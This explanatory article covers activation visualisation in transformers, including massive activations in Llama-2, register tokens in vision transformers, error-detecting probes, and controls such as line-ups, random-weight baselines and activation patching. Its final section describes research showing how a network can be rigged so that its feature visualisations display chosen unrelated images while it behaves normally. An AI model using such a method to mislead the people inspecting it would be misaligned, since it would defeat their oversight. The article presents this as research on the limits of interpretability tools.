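| Llama-2-7B | 1415, 2533 | the first token, and the first full stop or line break |
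| Llama-2-13B | 2100, 4743 | the first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | the first token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" and "of" |

These spikes differ from outlier features, which are coordinates with fairly large values at many tokens. In a tokens × coordinates picture, an outlier feature makes a vertical line, while a massive activation makes a single dot. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, and none were coordinates with massive activations.

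The spikes also hardly depend on the text, so readers can learn almost nothing about the prompt from the brightest cells in a picture of Llama-2-7B. Across Sun and colleagues' 100 texts, the standard deviation of each of the two largest activations was about 5.5% of its mean in Llama-2-7B and about 1% in Llama-2-13B.

### Setting them to zero or to their average

The model depends on these values even though they barely change. Sun and colleagues showed this by replacing the massive activations in the layer where they first appear, either with zero or with each activation's own average over the 100 texts, and then letting the rest of the forward pass continue. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five sets of questions.

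| Massive activations | Llama-2-7B: perplexity | Llama-2-7B: accuracy | Llama-2-13B: perplexity | Llama-2-13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting four massive activations to zero ruined Llama-2-7B's performance, while setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero had no effect. Replacing the massive activations with their averages changed almost nothing. The model depends on these values being large, but not on their small differences between texts. Sun and colleagues compare massive activations to a bias, a constant that a layer adds whatever the input is. The zero test alone might have led someone to conclude that massive activations carry vital information about the text.

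Raman and colleagues replaced massive activations with the mean of all the activations in the layer's output. That mean is close to zero, so their test resembles the zero test above, and the damage it did to most of their models only seems to contradict this result. GPT-2 was an exception, with perplexity rising only from 14.8 to 14.9 when they set the spikes to zero.

They also removed the spikes one step earlier, by setting the extreme neuron values inside the MLP to zero. The spikes then disappeared from the later layers too, but Llama-2-13B's perplexity rose only from 4.355 to 4.371, whereas zeroing the same spikes in the MLP's output had raised it to over a million. A possible reason is that zeroing a neuron removes its whole output vector, while zeroing the spikes removes a few entries of that vector and leaves the rest. The damage depends on how one removes a massive activation, so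 it is too simple to say that the model needs it.

### How a massive activation arises

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, plotted the three largest magnitudes in the residual stream at every depth, and separately what each attention and MLP sublayer adds. In Llama-2-7B, the MLP in layer 2 adds the spikes, and the MLP in layer 31 cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. Between those layers, the sublayers' additions to these coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spikes. A picture of layers against coordinates therefore shows a bright line through 29 layers that comes from a single addition. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer.

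The size of the spikes comes from the multiplication inside Llama's neurons. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in the spike-producing MLP of Llama-2-7B, the gate and the second number depend on nearly the same direction $s$ of the input. For an input vector $h$, the addition to a spike coordinate $k$ is then roughly

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $\lambda_k$ is a large constant set by the weights. If the input's component along $s$ doubles, the output becomes four times as large. Since all spike coordinates share the same $s$, they grow together and keep the same ratio to each other. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$, so they get no spike.

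The first token has a massive activation because it can attend only to itself. Each head gives it an attention weight of 1, so the attention sublayer in effect multiplies it by a fixed matrix, which turns almost any first token towards $s$. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2-7B's vocabulary first, 31,887 produced a massive activation. Full stops and line breaks are affected similarly because they attend mostly to themselves in many early-layer heads.

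This derivation assumes that the gate's nonlinear function leaves its input nearly unchanged. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in six models, and it roughly held only in Llama-2-7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the function's output had 16% of the length of its input.

Mao and colleagues found another explanation by plotting the input to the spike-producing MLP. In Llama-3.2-1B, the first token of a random text had a value of 8.8 in coordinate 894, while all its other coordinates were below 2 in magnitude. At the other four tokens, coordinate 894 was between about −0.8 and 1.0. To test whether this one value was responsible, they gave the MLP random numbers as input and swapped the largest one into coordinate 894. The output had massive activations, which did not appear when they swapped the largest number into coordinate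 0 or 1742 instead.

The reason is again a square. Suppose the coordinate has a large value $x$, and neuron $j$ reads it with weight $g_j$ for its gate and $u_j$ for its second number. If $g_jx$ is large and positive, the gate is about $g_jx$ and the second number is about $u_jx$, so the neuron adds

$$g_j u_j\,x^2 \times (\text{output vector of neuron } j)$$

If $g_jx$ is large and negative, the gate is close to zero and the neuron adds almost nothing. In Llama-3.2-1B, neuron 1417 dominates the sum over all neurons, and its output vector has the same few large entries as the massive activations. In Llama-2-7B, the controlling coordinate is 310, and two neurons contribute most of the sum.

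Massive activations in Llama-3.2-1B reach about 400, but the value that causes them is only 8.8. If both were plotted on a linear scale of 256 colours from 0 to 400, 8.8 would get colour 5 and look almost as dark as zero. Mao and colleagues found it because they plotted the MLP's input separately.

### Whether models have to develop them

Llama-2-7B depends on its massive activations, but a model with a different design can work without them. Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model in which every attention head has one extra learned key and value that stay the same for every text. The model developed no massive activations and performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2, which supports the idea that massive activations serve as constants for attention.

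Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied the norms:

| Design | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each sublayer, as in Llama | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| a second RMSNorm after each sublayer | 9.8 | 520 |
| an entry-by-entry function instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 153 |

The changes shrank the spikes without making predictions worse. All three models still had attention sinks, tokens that receive far more attention than their meaning would suggest, so attention sinks do not require massive activations. The kind of MLP mattered less, since models with GELU neurons also had activations above 3,000. Even a model without any MLPs reached 637 by building up the values over several layers.

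### How they grow during training

Pythia is a family of language models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. Gallego-Feliciano (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, used these copies to follow the ratio between the largest and the median activation, and found that a formula with five parameters describes its growth:

$$f(t) = A\,e^{-\lambda x_t}\ln(x_t) + K, \qquad x_t = \gamma t + t_0$$

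Here $t$ is the training step, and $A$, $\lambda$, $K$, $\gamma$ and $t_0$ are fitted separately to each layer. The logarithm makes the curve rise quickly at first, and the exponential can make it fall later. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports that the formula accounted for 98.4% of the variation on average across 188 layers, but a good fit does not explain why the growth stops.

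McClendon and colleagues traced the turning point to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. They took a small model near its peak and continued training it with and without weight decay. With weight decay, the median activation at the token with the spikes fell by 11% even when the learning rate stayed constant, while without it the median kept rising. The massive activation itself was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it levelled off rather than falling. Across different amounts of weight decay, its peak was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the amount, so four times as much decay would halve the peak. In larger models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that the largest activation was smaller with weight decay, at 3,818 compared with 12,275 without it.

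Which coordinates become massive depends on the random seed used in training. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different seeds. The three largest coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in the first version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first version, these three were already the largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. Coordinate 1415 therefore has no special significance outside Llama-2-7B.

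Dividing each picture in a series from training by its median can also make a massive activation appear to grow while it is shrinking. McClendon and colleagues point out that the median can shrink faster than the massive activation, which raises the ratio between them.

### Bright patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A picture with one number per token can therefore show each number at its patch's position in the image. It needs no folding, and neighbouring cells represent neighbouring patches. If each number is the L2 norm of the token's residual stream vector, rotating the residual stream does not change the picture.

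*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that DINOv2, a vision model from Meta that learns from images without labels, worked poorly with the object-finding method LOST, although its predecessor DINO had worked well. DINOv2's attention maps had isolated peaks. When Darcet and colleagues mapped the norm of each patch's output vector, a few patches had much larger norms than the rest in DINOv2 but not in DINO. Most of DINOv2's norms were between 0 and 100, but 2.37% were above 150.

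The bright patches were mostly in plain background areas and looked very similar to their neighbours. To find out what their vectors contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict various things from a single patch's vector:

| Prediction from one patch | Ordinary patch | Bright patch |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the image: accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The patch's own pixels: error | 18.38 | 25.23 |
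| Type of aircraft shown in the image: accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Model of car shown in the image: accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The bright patches contained less information about their own location than other patches did, and more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse them to store and process global information. The bright patches appeared only in the three largest of six DINOv2 model sizes, and only after a third of training. In the 40-layer model, they began to stand out around layer 15.

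If the model needs somewhere to do this work, extra tokens should make the bright patches unnecessary. Darcet and colleagues added register tokens, which have learned starting values, belong to no part of the image and are dropped at the end. They retrained DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP with four registers each, and the outliers among the patches disappeared in all three. On one set of images, scores with LOST rose from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 for DeiT-III, but fell slightly for OpenCLIP, from 38.8 to 37.1.

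*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) later traced the bright patches to a small set of "register neurons" that add the large values. Moving these neurons' activity to an extra token while the model runs gave results comparable to trained registers, without retraining. This experiment showed which neurons caused the problem that a norm map had located.

Researchers still disagree about what the registers do. Sun and colleagues replaced all register vectors in every layer of four DINOv2 models with their averages over 10,000 images. Image classification accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so for this task the registers seem to act as constants rather than store information about the image. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) instead links registers to high-level visual concepts and bright patches to structure and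 texture. It also reports that ablating features from the registers disrupts the model's representations much more. But ablation can disrupt a model even when the removed value is constant, as the zero test on Llama-2-7B shows.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) labels the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model as outliers. This allows comparisons between models whose norms have different ranges, but every model then has outliers, even one with no separate group of bright patches. DINOv2's norms formed two clear groups, which is stronger evidence of distinct outliers than a few bright cells on a colour scale.

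### Histograms of activations during training

People also use activation pictures to monitor training. fast.ai, a software library and course, can chart how the distribution of a layer's activations changes over time. Weights & Biases' *Visualize Failure* applies this chart to minGPT, a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare's writing.

Time runs from left to right, and each column is a histogram of one layer's activations at one training step. The vertical axis divides the values from −10 to 10 into 60 bins. The colour of a bin depends on how many activations fall into it:

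$$\text{colour value} = \ln(1 + \text{count})$$

The logarithm keeps rare values visible. A bin with 9 activations gets 2.3 and one with 9,999 gets 9.2, so the second is only four times as high on the colour scale, although it holds about a thousand times as many activations. Adding 1 to each count avoids taking the logarithm of zero for empty bins. A histogram ignores the order of the activations, so the arbitrary numbering of neurons does not affect it.

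*Visualize Failure* compares normal training with runs that use deliberately poor settings, such as a learning rate that is too high. In one of the poor runs, the initial embedding values come from PyTorch's default normal distribution, which has a standard deviation of 1, instead of minGPT's, which has a standard deviation of 0.02. Each bin is a third of a unit wide, so minGPT's values all fall into the two bins next to zero and make a thin bright line. PyTorch's values spread over about 18 bins, and Weights & Biases describes this broad band as a possible warning sign.

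A second chart shows the percentage of activations between −0.05 and 0.05. At the start of training, the figure would be about 99% with minGPT's embeddings and 4% with PyTorch's.

Such charts can also reveal a dead layer, in which all activations are stuck at zero. It would appear as a bright line at zero, and a layer that collapses during training would appear as a broad band that suddenly narrows to that line. But minGPT's healthy embedding layer also looks like a bright line at zero, so telling the two apart requires a chart of the same layer from a successful run. Weights & Biases suggests training once with deliberately bad settings to find the layers that change most, which in minGPT were the MLPs and the final linear layer. Weights & Biases based this advice on experiments with one small model and did not measure how often the charts catch a real problem.

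### Giving activations to an image model

Programs can also analyse activation pictures. *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACT-ViT, an error detector that predicts whether a language model's answer to a question is wrong from the model's activations as it answers. ACT-ViT treats these activations as a layers × tokens image. Each pixel has thousands of numbers, one for each coordinate of the activation vector, whereas a pixel in an ordinary colour image has three, for red, green and blue.

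The usual alternative is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation vector at one layer and one token. To see where a probe works best, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained a separate one for each layer at the first three and last three tokens of the answer. They plotted the results as heatmaps of layers against tokens, with colour showing each probe's AUC rather than how large the activations were. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen correct answer a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

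For questions about films, the position with the strongest signal differed between models. It was layer 14 at the first token in Mistral-7B, the middle layers towards the end of the answer in Llama-3-8B, and the last layers and last tokens in Qwen2.5-7B. Using Mistral's best position in the other two models lowered AUC by about 7 points.

ACT-ViT uses the whole tensor in three steps. It first max-pools the layers and tokens to an 8 by 100 grid. A matrix specific to each language model then converts the coordinates to a common size. Finally, a vision transformer cuts the grid into patches and makes the prediction. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested ACT-ViT on all 15 pairings of three language models with five datasets. It beat the best earlier method in 14 of them, by 0.54 to 7.05 points. The exception was Mistral-7B on film reviews, where ACT-ViT scored 97.03% and a probe scored 97.61%.

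Part of the gain comes from how ACT-ViT uses the grid. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues gave the same pooled activations to an ordinary network as one long list, it did worse than ACT-ViT in all 15 pairs. ACT-ViT could also apply what it had learned to a new language model. After they trained it on two of the models and adjusted only the matrix for the third, it beat the earlier methods in 13 of 15 cases.

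A newer method does without most of the picture. LOTUS, which *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* introduced in October 2026, summarises each coordinate over all the tokens of an answer. For nine middle layers, it records the coordinate's maximum, its 5th and 95th percentiles, and the same percentiles of its change from one layer to the next. It then compresses each table of layers and coordinates $X$ by multiplying it with a small matrix on each side:

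$$G = U_L^\top X\, U_F$$

$U_L$ combines the layers into four or five rows, and $U_F$ combines thousands of coordinates into 64 columns. LOTUS fits both matrices to preserve as much variation as possible, without using labels for which answers are wrong. This leaves 896 numbers per answer as input to a simple classifier.

LOTUS had a higher AUC than ACT-ViT in six of eight tests, which covered two language models and four datasets. Its largest lead was 5.04 points, but two of its leads were only 0.12 and 0.18. ACT-ViT led by 1.08 and 3.11 points on TriviaQA, the largest dataset, though ACT-ViT had to store almost four times as much data there. LOTUS discards token order, and restoring some of it never improved the score by more than 0.37 points. Token order therefore seems to add little for this task, although it makes a layers × tokens picture meaningful to a person.

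Neither detector shows that the language model uses the signal. In a machine translation example from Belinkov and Glass, a classifier could read the correct tense from a model's activations about 90% of the time, but only 79% of the translations had the correct tense.

A person looking at the same activations might not see any difference between right and wrong answers either. Suppose wrong answers shift each of 4,096 independent coordinates by 0.02 standard deviations, some up and some down. Judging by one coordinate gives an AUC of 50.6%, barely better than guessing. A classifier that has learned the direction of each shift can combine them and reach about 82%, similar to many of the probes. But on a colour map that shows z-scores from −3 to 3 in 256 colours, each colour covers 0.023 standard deviations, so the shift in each cell is smaller than one colour step.

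## What it takes for a picture to explain a computation

A pattern in an activation picture can be real without explaining what a layer does. People mean different things by "explain". They can use a picture to teach how transformers work in general, to describe what one model did with one input, or to support a claim about what a layer computes, and each of these uses needs its own evidence.

| Purpose | Example | Evidence it needs |
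|---|---|---|
| Teaching | "Attention carries information between tokens." | People learn more from it than from other material. |
| Describing | "Coordinate 1415 was 2,600 at the first token." | The values are correct, and others can recover them from the caption. |
| Identifying a function | "This layer works out the next item in a series." | Experiments tie the pattern to the task and to the model's output. |

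A beginner may learn attention well from a diagram with invented numbers, even though it doesn't describe any model, and learn nothing from an accurate map of 4,096 coordinates.

### Teaching how transformers work

The ANU School of Cybernetics designed LLM Brainscan, its live picture of a model's weights, for exhibitions. Negative weights are blue, positive ones are orange, and weights near zero are dark. A strip at the bottom shows the text the model generates, and visitors can speak into a microphone to steer it and add to the training data. Over a week of training, the output improves from blank to fluent prose, but most of the visible structure in the weights forms within the first day. A visitor can see that training organises the weights, but not which changes made the prose fluent. The School reports no study of what visitors learn.

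*AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) presents four animations for people without a technical background. Two show how a model generates text and two show how it is trained, with a simple and a detailed version of each. The animations replay stored results from models such as Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, so they run in an ordinary browser. Kasner and Dušek tried early versions with high-school students at outreach events and describe the feedback as "generally positive", but they did not measure learning.

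PyTorch's *Inside the Matrix* (2023) presents a tool called mm, which draws matrix multiplication in three dimensions. Each entry of the result is a sum of products:

$$c_{ij} = \sum_k a_{ik}\,b_{kj}$$

The formula for matrix multiplication has three indices, so the calculation can be drawn as a cube. The two input matrices lie on two faces and the result on a third. Each point inside holds one product, and adding the products along the $k$ direction gives one entry of the result. PyTorch's tool can join several cubes into a complete attention head and fill them with GPT-2's weights and activations. PyTorch argues for the design but reports no user study.

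Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence in *Transformer Explainer*. Their tool runs GPT-2 small in the browser, animates how each token's vector moves through the model, and lets people enter their own text. They recruited people who knew little about generative AI and randomly assigned them to the tool, a blog post or a video. Participants could study for up to 45 minutes before taking a seven-question multiple-choice quiz from memory. The final sample had 90 people, 30 in each group.

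People who used the tool answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other two groups (p = 0.021 for both comparisons). The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the tool had no advantage. But people who watched the video thought they had understood about as much as people who used the tool. Cho and colleagues suggest that a coherent story can create "illusory understanding", a feeling of having understood something without being able to recall it.

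Asking people whether a picture helped them is therefore a poor test of whether it did. In an earlier trial with 145 people, 74% preferred the tool to a blog post, but this is better evidence that they enjoyed using it than that they learned from it.

The quiz came right after the study period, so it did not measure how much people remember weeks later. Cho and colleagues also excluded 38 of the original 128 participants for signs of inattention or too little engagement, so the result applies to motivated learners. The blog post and the video had pictures too, so the result does not show that pictures themselves made the difference. Of the 30 people who used the tool, 26 named its interactivity as one of the most helpful features. The 30 users did comparatively badly on the MLP, the only topic without its own interactive elements.

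The tool also reduces norms to dots and residual connections to lines, because instructors warned that the details could overwhelm beginners. Someone could do well in the quiz and still mistakenly think that a picture of "layer 12" shows only what that layer added.

### Describing one model on one input

Describing activations takes less evidence than explaining a function, because a description claims less. For a description, the program must record the right activations, and the caption must let readers convert colours back to values. Readers can also compare two pictures of the same kind to see what changed, as valine did when further training damaged Mistral 7B.

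A description of a colour map applies only to the run that produced the map. In one example, an attention head in the middle of GPT-2 small was recorded with PyTorch on a text of 256 tokens. A few coordinates of the head's input had large values over long stretches of text, which appeared as vertical lines in the map, and the first token had unusual values in almost every coordinate. This was a single sample, although the first token's values were also unusual in other samples. Heads tended to show similar but not identical patterns from text to text.

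### A claim about reasoning in GPT-J

The blog post *Peering into LLM models* goes further and infers a function from pictures. It uses a modified version of Neuroscope, Nanda's tool for colouring each token of a text by one neuron's value. The model is GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers with 16,384 neurons each. One prompt contains three solved examples, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" followed by "Thursday", and then "apple, banana, cherry" for the model to continue. The model answers "mango".

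In the pictures, values above 3 are orange or red, values below 0 are blue, and everything in between is grey. The program kept only neurons whose value went above 3 or below 0 for at least one token. This left 50 to 500 neurons per layer, and the pictures show 20 to 30 of them. In early layers, single tokens stand out or the colours are mixed. In layer 27, the last one, many neurons have the same colour for the whole prompt. The post concludes that later layers are "pivotal for complex reasoning" and that the deduction possibly happens there.

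This conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The solid rows are a real regularity in the activations, not an accident or a product of the selection and the colour limits.
2. They depend on the prompt containing a series to continue.
3. The model uses these activations to produce its answer.
4. It uses them to work out the series, not for some other job that the answer also requires.

The post offers evidence for the solid rows but reports no experiment on the other three premises. Some details of the set-up also count against its conclusion. The activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, and the fruit series comes at the end of the prompt, so a neuron that is already red at "red, green, blue" cannot be responding to "apple, banana, cherry". It may be responding to the format of the prompt, or to nothing in particular.

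GPT-J's neurons use GELU, whose output never falls below about −0.17. If the program recorded the neurons' outputs after GELU, a solid blue row simply shows a neuron that stayed almost switched off for the entire prompt.

The answer "mango" is also weak evidence of deduction. The prompt describes the series as "Alphabetical order of fruit names", and most fruits come after "cherry" in the alphabet, so a model that just named a common fruit would probably be right.

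### Picking the real picture out of a line-up

People easily see patterns in random data. In *Graphical inference for infovis*, Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010) show nine histograms of random samples from the same flat distribution, presented as the accuracy of 500 people on nine tasks. Accuracy seems to peak around 70% in one histogram, and few people seem to score between 20% and 30% in another. Wickham and colleagues recommend looking at plots of random data before the plot of the real data, to learn how uneven random data can look.

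A more formal check is the line-up, which Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, modelled on police line-ups:

1. Decide what structure the picture is supposed to show, and find a way to produce data without it.
2. Produce 19 such data sets and draw them exactly like the real one.
3. Put the real picture at a random position among these decoys.
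4. Ask someone who has never seen it which of the 20 pictures differs most from the others.

If the real data have no such structure, each picture is equally likely to stand out. With 19 decoys, the chance of picking the real one by luck is 1 in 20, or 5%. Lowering that to 1% would take 99 decoys, more than most people are willing to look at.

Several viewers can take part instead. If $K$ people each have a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real picture, the chance that at least $k$ of them do so is

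$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{m=k}^{K} \binom{K}{m}\left(\frac{1}{20}\right)^{m}\left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{K-m}$$

(Both papers print the inequality the wrong way round.) With five viewers, the chance of at least one lucky pick is 22.6%, of at least two 2.3%, and of at least three 0.12%.

This calculation assumes that the viewers' choices are independent, but they are all looking at the same real picture. If it looks odd by chance, all five may choose it. Repeating the line-up with pictures from new prompts therefore gives better evidence than showing the same line-up to more people.

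The result also depends on how the decoys are made. In the GPT-J pictures, each row is a neuron and each column a token. Shuffling all the cells would break up the solid rows, and anyone could find the real picture. Finding it would show that a neuron tends to have similar values at different tokens, which is expected because each neuron has its own weights and constant. Shuffling the values separately within each row would keep the solid rows, which show nothing about any particular token, so the decoys would look much like the real picture.

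The decoys also have to go through the same selection as the real data. If the program picks the 30 most extreme neurons from the real activations but 30 random neurons from the shuffled ones, viewers may be able to tell the pictures apart only because the neurons were selected differently.

When a viewer picks out the real picture, it helps to ask what they reacted to, since the pick alone doesn't show this. If they pick the wrong one, the pattern may still be present, because, as Wickham and colleagues note, failing to pick out a suspect is no evidence of innocence. People can test themselves only once, since they may recognise the real picture the next time.

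### Matched prompts

To find out whether the solid rows have anything to do with reasoning, someone has to compare the original prompt with others that lack a series but have the same length, format and kind of words. For example, the three solved examples could keep their layout but contain unrelated words, and the question could ask for the word after "apple, window, seven".

The line-up also works here, this time with 19 decoys that are layer-27 pictures of the same neurons for prompts without a series. If viewers cannot pick out the prompt with a series, the pictures show no visible sign of reasoning. If they can, the next step is to measure the difference numerically on new prompts, because a single prompt may stand out for its vocabulary or punctuation.

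Neurons that stay red for all 20 prompts would resemble the massive activations in Llama-2-7B, which hardly vary from text to text. Such neurons could still be necessary for the answer, but their colour would not be a sign of deduction.

### Comparing a trained model with an untrained one

An untrained transformer has the same architecture as a trained one and can process the same text, but it cannot continue a series. If its activations show the same pattern as the trained model's, the pattern does not require any learned ability.

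An untrained GPT-J might well have more rows of solid colour in its later layers than in its earlier ones. With random weights, attention tends to spread fairly evenly over the earlier tokens. Each layer then adds a similar average at many positions, which may make the tokens' vectors more alike with depth. A neuron that receives similar vectors has similar values, so its row would be close to one colour. *Peering into LLM models* does not compare the trained model with an untrained one.

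This control has shown that some convincing pictures hardly depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied it to saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by how much it seems to matter to a classifier. They replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained classifiers on images with shuffled labels, so the classifiers could only memorise them.

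Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps for random classifiers as for trained ones. These maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, so those two methods passed the test.

A third result shows how the choice of colours can mislead. Some methods multiply each pixel's value by the gradient, which measures how strongly the classifier's output responds to that pixel. Take four pixels with the values (0, 0, 1, 1):

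| Classifier | Gradient | Pixel times gradient | Size without the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | (0.3, −0.2, 0.9, 0.4) | (0, 0, 0.9, 0.4) | (0, 0, 0.9, 0.4) |
| Random | (−0.5, 0.8, −0.6, 0.7) | (0, 0, −0.6, 0.7) | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.7) |

Both maps are blank on the left and bright on the right because the image is. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a photographed bird in the map after randomising several blocks of the network. When they took the signs into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. A map of magnitudes hid this change, much as an activation picture that shows only magnitudes hides whether a layer adds or cancels.

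*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the data. It uses images with more than one object, only one of which determines the correct label. On these images, guided backpropagation passes the test too, and its maps highlight the object the classifier relies on. This result weakens the case against guided backpropagation but supports the use of controls. Two classifiers that receive the same image but perform different tasks should produce different maps.

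Similar problems have turned up with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from randomised versions of the same models. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of what activates each feature, then judged which marked tokens in other texts fit that explanation.

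In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores were near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random starting vector every time it occurred. A random transformer evidently preserves enough information about its input for an autoencoder to find explainable units.

However, the units in random models mostly responded to one token or a few, such as a particular word, while those in the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, which fits with more abstract features. The explanation score did not reflect this difference. In smaller models, the score separated trained from random versions better, so the problem may not affect every model equally.

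One of Heap and colleagues' methods can be used to test GPT-J in this way: fill each weight matrix with random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained weights. For Pythia, the weights from before training are also available. Heap and colleagues found that models with matched random weights resembled trained models more closely than models with the pre-training weights did, perhaps because the pre-training weights have different magnitudes from the trained ones.

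### Ablation and activation patching

To find out whether a model uses a pattern, someone has to change it and look at the output. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe visualisation as a way to generate hypotheses and intervention as a way to test them. They list three common replacements for an activation $f(x)$:

$$f(x) \leftarrow 0, \qquad f(x) \leftarrow \text{its average over many inputs}, \qquad f(x) \leftarrow f(\tilde{x})$$

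Ablation replaces an activation with zero or its average. Activation patching replaces it with its value from a run on another input $\tilde{x}$.

Someone could replace the activations of the red neurons in layer 27 of GPT-J with their averages over ordinary text and check whether the model still predicts "mango". Averages are better than zeros because the neurons may act as constants, like the massive activations of Llama-2-7B.

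The test also needs a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen neurons and with prompts that require no reasoning. If the ablation makes the model worse at everything, the neurons matter, but not specifically for deduction. If nothing changes, other neurons may carry the same information. (The dispute over attention maps as explanations also turns partly on whether models depend on the weights those maps show.)

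Even intervention results need to be compared with a random baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders in which some parts stayed at or close to their random starting values. In a test of targeted changes to a language model's behaviour, these versions scored 0.73 and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72. On explainability, the partly random versions scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. A successful intervention therefore does not prove that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

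Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate activation patching on a transformer that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are images of a sound's frequencies over time. They ran the model on a recording of rain but replaced the first MLP's output with the output that MLP produced for a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the model's classification changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. The same happened when they patched either of the next two MLPs instead.

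Cirillo and colleagues conclude that these early layers are causally responsible for the prediction. The experiment shows that the first MLP's output matters, but it doesn't establish what the MLP does. The MLP may recognise vacuum cleaners, or it may only pass on details of the sound that later layers need. A claim about its function needs a more specific prediction.

Number series offer a way to make one. Suppose the model correctly continues both of these:

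- 1, 4, 7, 10, with the answer 13
- 20, 22, 24, 26, with the answer 28

Someone runs the model on 1, 4, 7, 10 and patches in a group of neurons from the run on 20, 22, 24, 26. The new answer depends on what these neurons contribute:

| What the neurons carry | Answer after patching |
|---|---|
| The step between numbers | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| The last number | 26 + 3 = 29 |
| The finished answer | 28 |
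| Nothing this answer depends on | 13 |

Plain ablation could not distinguish the first three cases, because the model might fail in all of them. An answer of 12 would be good evidence that the neurons represent the step, especially if many other pairs of series gave equivalent results.

The choice of layer also matters because layer 27 is GPT-J's last, so no later layer could take a step from its neurons and add it to 10. Patching them could at most transfer the finished answer, and would not show where the model worked it out. If patching an earlier layer led to 12 and patching a later one led to 28, that would suggest the model does the addition between them.

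Testing every neuron separately would take 28 × 16,384 = 458,752 forward passes for each pair of prompts. Attribution patching is a faster approximation. It estimates the change in some measure $M$ of the output, such as the score for one answer, from the gradient:

$$\Delta M \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial f(x)} \cdot \big(f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)\big)$$

This approximation needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all neurons together. It assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation, which may be very inaccurate when a replacement changes the activation a lot. A sensible procedure is to use the approximation to choose promising neurons and then actually patch them.

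### Pictures that differ from the computation

A network can also behave normally while its pictures show something unrelated to that behaviour. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed this for feature visualisations, synthetic images that a program adjusts until they activate a chosen unit of an image classifier as strongly as possible. People use these images to guess what the unit detects.

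Geirhos and colleagues added a classifier that tells photographs from synthetic images and used it as a switch. In simplified form, with $F$ for a unit that responds to feathers, $D$ for one that responds to doughnuts, $k$ for a large constant, and $E$ equal to 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, the new unit computes

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E)) + \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE)$$

For a photograph, the second term is zero, so the unit responds to feathers. For a synthetic image, the first term is zero, so the visualisation shows a doughnut. This method can make units display any chosen image, including the *Mona Lisa*, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Another method gave all 512 units in one layer of a different network nearly identical visualisations without changing accuracy.

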